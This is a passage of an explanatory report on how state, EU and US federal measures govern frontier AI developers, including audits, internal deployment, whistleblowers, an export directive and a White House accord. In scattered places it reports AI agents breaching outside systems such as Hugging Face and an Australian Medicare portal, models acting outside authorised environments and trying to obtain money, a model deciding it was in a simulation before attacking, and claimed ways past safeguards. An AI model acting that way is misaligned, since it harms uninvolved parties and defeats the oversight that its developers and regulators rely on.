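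The EU has a similar difficulty. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines whether the Hugging Face breach would be a "serious incident" under the Act. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure in EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines recognise this mismatch. The EU's code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act, does cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, and developers that sign it must report them within five days. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

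The Medicare case shows how much the deadlines could matter. OpenAI had an internal record of the breach by 11 August, American time. If the breach had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 14 August and a 15-day deadline on 26 August. OpenAI contacted the Australian government on 10 September. But even a prompt report under SB 53 would have gone to an office in California, and the law doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. A deadline also couldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because the deadlines run from discovery.

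### Who checks what the companies say

California considered mandatory audits, but the final version of SB 53 requires none. An earlier version required them every year from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Another California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers they certified. A third, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced, neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 would have let the state veto internal use of a model.

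Illinois is the first state to require audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. In the Senate's version of the law, the developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted copies of published documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take nothing away. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

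The developer pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. It isn't clear whether this rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic.

The audit's main weakness is that the auditor checks only whether the company has the required documents, has followed its own framework and has adequate internal controls. A company with an undemanding framework could pass while running a model that many experts would consider unsafe. Still, an auditor might well have found a problem such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

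Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models directly. It can demand documents, test the models itself or through independent experts, and request access to source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market. In Bovens's terms, the Commission is the most complete forum of the four. Its commissioners answer to an elected parliament, though voters don't choose them directly.

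### One unreleased model under four laws

All these checks are easier to apply to a product than to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the laws and one federal bill deal with internal use. They wrote in January, before Illinois passed its law and the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so their analysis is worth repeating with a concrete case.

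Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model in California with 3 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. For six months, 400 engineers use it to write code and run experiments, with fewer safeguards than a public model would have.

In California, the company doesn't have to publish a report on the model, because SB 53 requires one only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and lending it to an outside tester doesn't count. The company's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". Use by 400 engineers probably qualifies, but a trial by ten might not. The company would also send the Office of Emergency Services about two confidential summaries of internal risk over the six months, unless it set a different reasonable schedule.

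New York's rules on internal use are nearly identical, but they apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If all the engineers and computers are in California, the model may fall outside the law. Large developers also have to register with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so the state knows which companies to watch but not which models they have.

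Illinois also requires registration, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that developers there must also regularly submit summaries of internal risk. The audit makes the biggest difference because, from 2028, an auditor could ask whether the company assessed this model before its engineers relied on it, and could see the assessment behind the summary. However, the audit might happen months after the engineers stopped using the model.

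The EU's position is the least certain. The AI Act treats a company as putting a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use. A recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding, adds that a model inside such a system should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that a company actually uses internally. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that speeding up commercial AI development doesn't qualify. The recital makes an exception for some purely internal processes, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. A model of this size would be presumed to have systemic risk.

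No court has tested this reading. Where the engineers work would also matter, since a model used only in California may never come under EU law. If the Act does apply, Kwon and Casper expect the Commission to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. They read the code of practice as requiring the detailed report only when a developer puts a model on the market. With no model on the market to recall, the Commission's recall power would be of little use, but it could still require the company to reduce the risk.

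### Having to know before you can ask

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. The first is unclear scope, such as the missing definition of "extensively". The second is that the laws are written for models that stay much the same between reviews. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then adjusts it every day in February and connects it to more of the company's tools. By March the model's abilities may have changed a great deal, but if the company judges each change to be minor, none of them triggers a new disclosure. The quarterly summary is already out of date when it arrives.

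The third gap is the most serious. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. For an internal model, the regulator may be unable to take the first step. It needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do and how staff use it, but it may have no right to demand these facts until it has shown that the law applies. It also can't learn about the model from customers, journalists or competitors, as it could if the model had been released.

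Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to approach. The enacted laws have the same problem to a lesser degree. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives a summary but has no express power to demand the test results behind it. The Attorney General can generally subpoena documents in an investigation, but needs some reason to open one.

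In practice, regulators have more difficulty knowing what to ask for than which company to ask. Only a few American companies train models this large, and they are well known in the field. New York and Illinois also have registration to identify newcomers. But even an official who knew Anthropic well would not have known to ask about Model 2 if Anthropic hadn't chosen to describe it in a risk report. If the official had asked in general terms about every dangerous internal model, the company would have decided which models qualified.

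The summaries help because they are compulsory and regular, so a regulator can learn of a risk without having to suspect it first. A company that left out a model it had assessed would be breaking the law, but somebody would have to discover the omission. A summary that is accurate but vague might not break any rule.

Kwon and Casper suggest several changes, each with a drawback. The law could apply to any model that does important work, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. This would target the right models but still depend on what companies report. It could instead apply once a model has used a fixed amount of computing power in operation, which is easier to measure but may not reflect how dangerous the model is. Companies could also have to keep records that an inspector can examine, or hand over the test data behind their summaries. Other industries accept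 similar oversight without giving away trade secrets. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

### Protection for employees who speak out

Employees can tell a regulator what to ask for, and SB 53 protects some of them. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors, for instance, lost the protection they had in an earlier draft. This matters because tens of thousands of contractors have tested one company's models.

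The law's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

This could matter to Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. SB 53's whistleblower chapter would not protect his conversations with METR, which he says OpenAI gave as the reason for dismissing him. It could protect his warnings inside the company, because it covers warnings to managers. If he sued, he would have to show that he was a covered employee, that his warnings met the law's test of danger or illegality, and that they contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

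SB 53 also requires a large developer to give covered staff an anonymous way to report concerns, update them every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its directors every quarter, though directors accused of wrongdoing don't see the reports about themselves. A court can order a temporary remedy while a case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would discourage other employees from speaking up. Staff outside the risk teams can still use California's general whistleblower law.

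Illinois copied much of this, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the law's distinctive features. Sources disagree about New York. Mondaq says all three states require whistleblower protection, while Kwon and Casper found none in the RAISE Act. New York's general labour law does protect employees who report dangers or illegal conduct to a supervisor or a public body. According to Tam, Connecticut has passed a narrower law, mainly on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

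### What older laws can do after harm

Victims can't sue under these state laws. In California, only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, and the Illinois Senate's text rules out private lawsuits for violations of the act. But both states left other legal claims intact, including some that long predate AI.

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argues that AI executives talk as if no laws applied to them, when product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law all do. Several judges have already let lawsuits against AI companies proceed past the first stage. After the breach of Hugging Face and similar breaches, she wants state and federal enforcers to hold executives responsible immediately, and to hold them personally liable where the law allows.

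Hugging Face's most natural claim would be negligence, for which it would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to meet that duty and caused it harm. The alerts that OpenAI received in June and early July would be strong evidence that it should have acted sooner. The claim might still fail, because American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and a hacked company's losses may be mostly the cost of investigation and repair.

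Product liability applies when a defective product injures someone, so it could help a customer harmed by a released model. It doesn't fit a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, not companies.

Consumer protection law prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. Its advantage is that a public authority can act without waiting for a victim to sue. It would apply most clearly if a developer claimed to customers that it had safeguards it didn't have. It is harder to apply to a breach of a company that isn't a customer.

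The main American computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access without authorisation. A court can't convict a model, so prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access. That would be very difficult in Anthropic's case, which began with a misconfiguration. OpenAI's response to the June alert looks worse, but a bad decision about an alert isn't the same as intending to break into Hugging Face.

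Khan is right that existing law applies, and the threat of a large judgment may influence a company more than a $1 million fine. But she says Congress must also legislate, and she complains that judges go easy on corporate lawbreaking and that the current administration has stopped enforcing the law against the wealthy. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and the victims of an AI agent often don't know they were harmed until the developer tells them.

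Once a lawsuit gets past its early stages, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services neither power.

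## How have governments and legislatures stepped in without new laws?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but the US government has affected who can use them. In 2026 it invited developers to share models early, cut off access to two models by letter, and signed a voluntary accord with six technology executives. Legislators and agencies also questioned the companies, and sometimes the government.

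Most of these steps came from elected politicians or people who answer to them, so the steps have a link to voters that a company's own decisions lack. But an elected government can make a particular decision without having to explain it to anyone. The table covers three questions about each step.

| Step | Did a statute authorise it? | What could the public see? | Who could review it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
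| Executive order on early access | A voluntary scheme needs little authority | The order, but not the threshold | Nobody can enforce it in court |
| Export directive | The government says so, but lawyers disagree | The letter, once the press had published it | The department that issued it, and courts within limits |
| Request to delay GPT-5.6 | None known | Press reports | No formal route |
| White House accord | No | A one-page text | Each company's own board and auditor |
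| Federal model testing | No statute defines the testing centre's role | Some of the results | Congress, mainly through the budget |
| Letters from one member of Congress | No power to compel an answer | The member's letters | Not applicable |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Yes | Usually little until it ends | Courts |

### An invitation to share models early

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can't impose duties on private companies unless a statute gives the president that power. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, didn't try to. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with four parts:

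1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

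The 30 days come before the first partners get the model, not just before its public release, so the government would see it before anyone else outside the company.

Trump signed the order in private. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final text cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The order also rules out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licences. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, secured this exclusion because he thought licensing would let the biggest companies shape the rules in their favour.

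Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI as saying that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". An elected president issued the order, but Congress never voted on it.

Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that an early version of the plan would not provide meaningful oversight because the review couldn't block a model. That objection still applies to the final order. The threshold also covers only cybersecurity, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. If a company kept a model for its own staff, the 30-day period would never begin.

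Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't judge whether the government is worried about the right models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, where a published law sets out when officials can demand access. Some secrecy seems reasonable, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, but the case for withholding even a general description seems weaker.

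### The letter that shut down two models

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, just after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within the country, with financial and civil penalties for disobeying.

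The restriction applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed online.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The reasons came out through officials, advisers and the company, and they conflict:

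- An unnamed official told Axios that another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.
- Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. On his account, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.
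- Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic's account implies that the government overreacted badly, while Sacks's implies that Anthropic kept selling a dangerous product after a warning. The government did not initially publish its order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted, so outsiders had no good way to judge which account was right.

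### Was it legal, and could anyone appeal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

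Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a few listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no such use. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

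The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Giving someone a copy of the weights would probably qualify. A Fable user, though, receives only answers to prompts, not the weights or the source code.

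The department could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. But its own rules weaken that argument, because they don't treat a program's finished, machine-readable form as released technology, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House of Representatives also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls its backing "novel and uncertain".

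Anthropic had few ways to challenge the decision. The department's rules generally send appeals to the under secretary who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, who would have been reviewing an export control that his own bureau administered. The export statute also exempts most decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that using a model remotely is not a release of technology. Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated.

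After about two and a half weeks, the department partly reversed the restriction. Lutnick wrote in a second letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. That phrase gives other developers no standard to apply to their own models. Mythos 5 returned first, for a set of government-approved American organisations. Fable has since returned to general sale.

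The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. This appears to have been only a request, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. RUSI's analysis observes that the government can order companies to provide what they now offer voluntarily.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export directive, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. These facts made the directive look like punishment. The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence against that reading, because it suggests that officials were worried about more than one company's models.

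The directive showed that a government could overrule a frontier developer within days, which none of the state laws allows. Amodei had argued earlier in June that governments should have such a power if it rests on outside assessment and includes safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The directive was a form of democratic control, because it came from a department that answers to an elected president. But the department gave no public reasons at the time, and the only clear route of appeal was to the department itself.

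### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

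IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should have:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that are meant to stop it from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and ensures that problems get fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
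4. an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the process and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Under the accord, the company chooses its auditor, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the company to show the findings to the government or the public.

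Some of the companies already had much of this in place. OpenAI had a board committee on safety, and two weeks earlier both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. The accord may matter more at xAI, whose own framework has gaps. It also gives critics a short public list they can use to judge all six companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the day's announcements as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

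Trump said he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain what it would be able to do.

### Government testing by agreement

On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. As a result, the federal testing centre changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes the centre's job in a document of the same name.

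The centre tests models under voluntary agreements. On 5 May it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, some of which can take place in classified settings.

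These are good conditions for finding out what a model can do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on what the centre finds. Passing its tests doesn't protect a company either. Anthropic had an agreement with the centre, and the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but Lutnick's letter still arrived three days after it.

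The centre also has a small budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. METR alone raised commitments of almost five times that amount in six months.

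Politicians can easily interfere with the centre's work, because no statute defines its responsibilities. In April the White House removed its new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

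That ban can't have been complete or permanent, because the centre's website now lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. If assessments of Chinese models are published while those of American models stay private, Americans will learn more about Chinese models than about American ones. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a role in tension with impartial testing.

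The UK AI Security Institute works similarly. It has no regulatory powers, so companies face no penalty if they refuse to let it test their models. But it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and the American centre with none, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos. The institute also publishes unwelcome results, such as the unsanctioned actions it recorded in its own tests in August.

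The institute's lack of power may even help it get access to models. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. A government tester that can't punish a company may therefore learn more than one that can, though it has to persuade somebody else to act on what it finds.

### What legislators and agencies could ask

Legislators learned more about the export directive by questioning the government than the public had learned from the letter. In July the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Kessler at a budget hearing, where his bureau was seeking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. S&P Global (2026) reports that he admitted other departments had not reviewed the directive. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but he said that "is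 informed" letters don't need their approval.

Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to NIST's testing centre. Transformer's account makes this answer less convincing. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, but its results had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over.

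Members of both parties were unhappy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not mean more national security. He also warned that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route in the June order.

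This hearing had most of the elements of Bovens's definition of accountability. An official explained a decision, elected members questioned and criticised it, and Congress could refuse him the money. The hearing took place about a month after the shutdown, too late to help the customers who had lost access.

A single member of Congress has much less power over a company. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August about the three breaches it had disclosed in July. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In his second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked for full answers by 15 September. Among the questions he said Anthropic had not fully answered were:

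- how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether Anthropic had told anyone;
- which of Anthropic's own systems a compromised model could reach;
- whether the three breaches were the only ones;
- whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual activity before 23 July;
- how a model had tried to obtain money, and how close it came to succeeding.

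Casar had asked Anthropic about other breaches. Later in September, the company disclosed a fourth, which it had found in August. It isn't clear whether Anthropic knew about this breach when it replied to him.

Casar also wanted Anthropic to release its logs. He argued that without them, nobody outside the company could test its claim that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented all three breaches. Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding logs that might help an attacker, or a list of vulnerable internal systems. But these security concerns don't explain why it couldn't say how often its models had gone beyond their limits.

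Casar's second letter cited no power to compel an answer. House committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees, and his party was in the minority. He did get Anthropic to put some of its account in writing. According to the letter, Anthropic told him that Mythos 5 had recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

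The Senate inquiry into OpenAI may have more force, because Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. The Federal Trade Commission, which has been investigating AI developers, can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. It enforces consumer protection law, so it may ask more about what companies told their customers than about whether a model was safe to train. The commission might learn what Casar couldn't, but it normally keeps its investigations confidential until it sues or settles, so the public might not find out for some time.

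### People in other countries

The accord refers to a positive future for "the American people and the world", but only the American president and the heads of American companies signed it. People elsewhere have even less say over an export directive. American and overseas customers both lost Fable and Mythos overnight, but the Americans could complain to a representative in Congress. Foreigners outside the United States can't vote there and generally can't rely on its constitution in court.

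Their own governments didn't have much influence either. European leaders met Trump and AI executives, including Amodei, around the G7 summit in Évian, France, shortly after the shutdown, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive.

RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards building their own models or using open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The European Commission has announced a package of measures on technological independence, and a group of British companies plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. These plans would take years, and a single interruption may not change many customers' habits. Axios reported a surge in the use of Chinese open models that summer, but attributed it to their lower cost. If the directive does lead some customers to switch to open models, nobody will be able to recall those models, whereas one company could turn off the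 model they used before in an evening.

Foreign parliaments can hold their own inquiries. Australia's parliament held a hearing on 6 October, less than two weeks after the public learned of the Medicare breach. Its committees can summon witnesses who are in the country, but they have no practical way to force an executive in San Francisco to appear.

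## Is it wrong for private companies to make these decisions?

Even if an AI company obeyed every law that applies to it, critics would still object that it should not be the one to decide how much danger other people should face. They have at least four different arguments for this, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Risk without consent

One argument is about the people who would suffer if containment failed:

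1. Training, using or releasing a frontier model exposes outsiders to a risk of serious harm.
2. Exposing people to such a risk is wrong unless they have consented to it.
3. Most of the people at risk have not consented.
4. So it is wrong for companies to train, use or release these models.

The incidents of 2026 partly support the first premise. They showed that models can break into strangers' systems, but the known damage was modest. The third premise looks true. Customers accept a contract, but Hugging Face never agreed to be a target, and Australians had no say over the agent that got into their Medicare portal.

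The second premise is too strong. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent, and if drivers needed everyone's consent, a single pedestrian could ban all driving. Airlines, chemical plants and drug makers also take risks with other people's lives, and few people think private ownership alone makes this wrong.

However, these firms take their risks under general law. Drivers need a licence and insurance and must keep to a speed limit. Pedestrians can vote for the people who set that limit, and most benefit from roads. Julie Guirado, who runs the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, argues in Persuasion (2026) that cars, aviation, medicines and nuclear energy all now operate within a system of accountability that took time to build. We can therefore correct the second premise. Imposing a risk without each person's consent is acceptable if general rules limit the risk,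 the people exposed have some say in the rules, and victims can get compensation.

AI companies only partly meet this standard. Elected legislatures in three American states have passed laws on frontier models, but those laws mostly let each developer choose its own limits as long as it publishes them.

Compensation is a harder problem. Car crashes happen one at a time, so insurers can pay for them out of many drivers' premiums. Suppose a model exposes each of the world's 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is 8,000 deaths on average. If the deaths would happen separately, a rich company might be able to compensate the families. If the risk is instead a one-in-a-million chance of everybody dying together, the average is the same, but nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

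Sam Altman has said OpenAI believes that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (quoted in Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). He also wants people to have agency. He is right that caution can delay or prevent benefits. Nobody asks patients whether they will accept a later cure, and Anthropic's filters already slow down some biologists. Someone who misses a benefit usually has a weaker complaint than someone who is injured, but the loss still counts.

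This is a good argument for trading some safety for some benefit, but it doesn't justify OpenAI choosing that trade for everyone else. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

### Judging safety while profiting from speed

A second argument is that developers shouldn't have the final say in judging the evidence about their own models. A developer usually earns more by releasing a model sooner, and people with a stake in the answer tend to judge evidence less reliably, even when they are honest.

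Guirado blames incentives rather than bad faith. Each company thinks that if it doesn't build the next model, a rival will. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, argues that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks or decide how much risk society accepts.

The record of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which must have cost it money. Companies also have a long-term interest in avoiding a disaster. But a conflict of interest is most likely to matter in close calls, such as OpenAI's decision in June to let an evaluation continue after an alert. We don't know whether commercial pressure affected that decision, but the conflict is a problem either way, just as a judge who owns shares in one of the parties should step aside even if nobody can prove bias.

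The best reply is that a developer's staff know their model better than any official does and can act faster in an emergency, when hours matter. The Hugging Face breach, for example, moved too fast for an agency that has to arrange a meeting before it can act.

This is a good reason to let companies stop a model without asking anyone. But restarting one is rarely an emergency. OpenAI resumed training this autumn weeks before it told the public. An outside body could have reviewed the repairs before training resumed. A delay would have cost OpenAI money, which is why its judgement needs a check. The same applies to most releases, which companies plan well in advance.

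Companies also say that some safety information must stay secret. They are right, since a description of a weak point in a sandbox could help an attacker. This justifies limiting who checks a company's evidence, but an outside inspector bound to confidentiality can still read what the public can't, as METR does at Anthropic.

Giving the job to a government doesn't automatically remove the conflict of interest. Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating the companies, as saying "We need to win this SI [super intelligence] race absolutely". An official who badly wants American companies to win also has a reason to approve their models quickly.

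### Power that others cannot contest

The third argument would apply even if the companies judged every risk correctly. It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom requires more than being left alone. His best-known example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is still unfree because the master could start at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination. Applied to AI companies, the argument is:

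1. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will and the other has no effective way to control or contest this.
2. Control of frontier models gives a few executives this power over many people.
3. Domination is wrong even when the powerful behave well.
4. So it is wrong for a few executives to have this control.

The second premise needs the most scrutiny. For Pettit, interfering with someone means deliberately making their choices worse, and refusing to sell them something usually doesn't count. Anthropic therefore doesn't dominate a security firm just by rejecting its application to use Mythos. The case that Anthropic dominates a firm is stronger if the firm has built its work around the model, since Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion. Even then, the firm may be able to switch to OpenAI.

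Competition stops protecting people if one company gets far ahead and keeps its best model for itself, as Stix and colleagues feared. If that model could break into most computer systems, the company would have power over nearly everyone, even if it never used that power. There is no public evidence that any company has this much power today, but the worry is plausible because OpenAI has already given Astra its top rating for cybersecurity risk.

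In *Private Government* (2017), a book about employers and workers, Elizabeth Anderson argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when the people taking the orders have no say in it and the people giving them don't have to answer for what they do. This description fits AI companies' own staff, including the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, better than it fits the public, because a company like Anthropic can't give orders to someone in Ohio or Kenya.

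Anderson lists four protections for people living under any government: the ability to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights and a voice. Applicants to Anthropic's verification programme can leave for a competitor, and the programme's criteria are now published, which is a start on the rule of law. Applicants have few rights if Anthropic rejects them and no formal voice in writing the criteria.

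Seth Lazar writes about power that people exercise through computing systems such as social media, search engines and chatbots. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) argues that we shouldn't simply eliminate this power, and that it can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it.

Anthropic uses a filter to stop Claude Fable from helping with most biology research. The filter's purpose, to make biological weapons harder to build, is easy to justify. The procedure is harder to justify, because Anthropic writes the rule, applies it and judges any exceptions. Anthropic's authority comes mainly from contracts with its customers, and the people a weapon would kill are not part of those contracts. A company can therefore choose the right policy and still fall short on procedure and authority.

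Automation could make this worse. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) says that generative AI will take over many roles from human decision-makers who could be held to account. At an AI company, those decision-makers would include some of the employees who can now refuse an order or report a danger.

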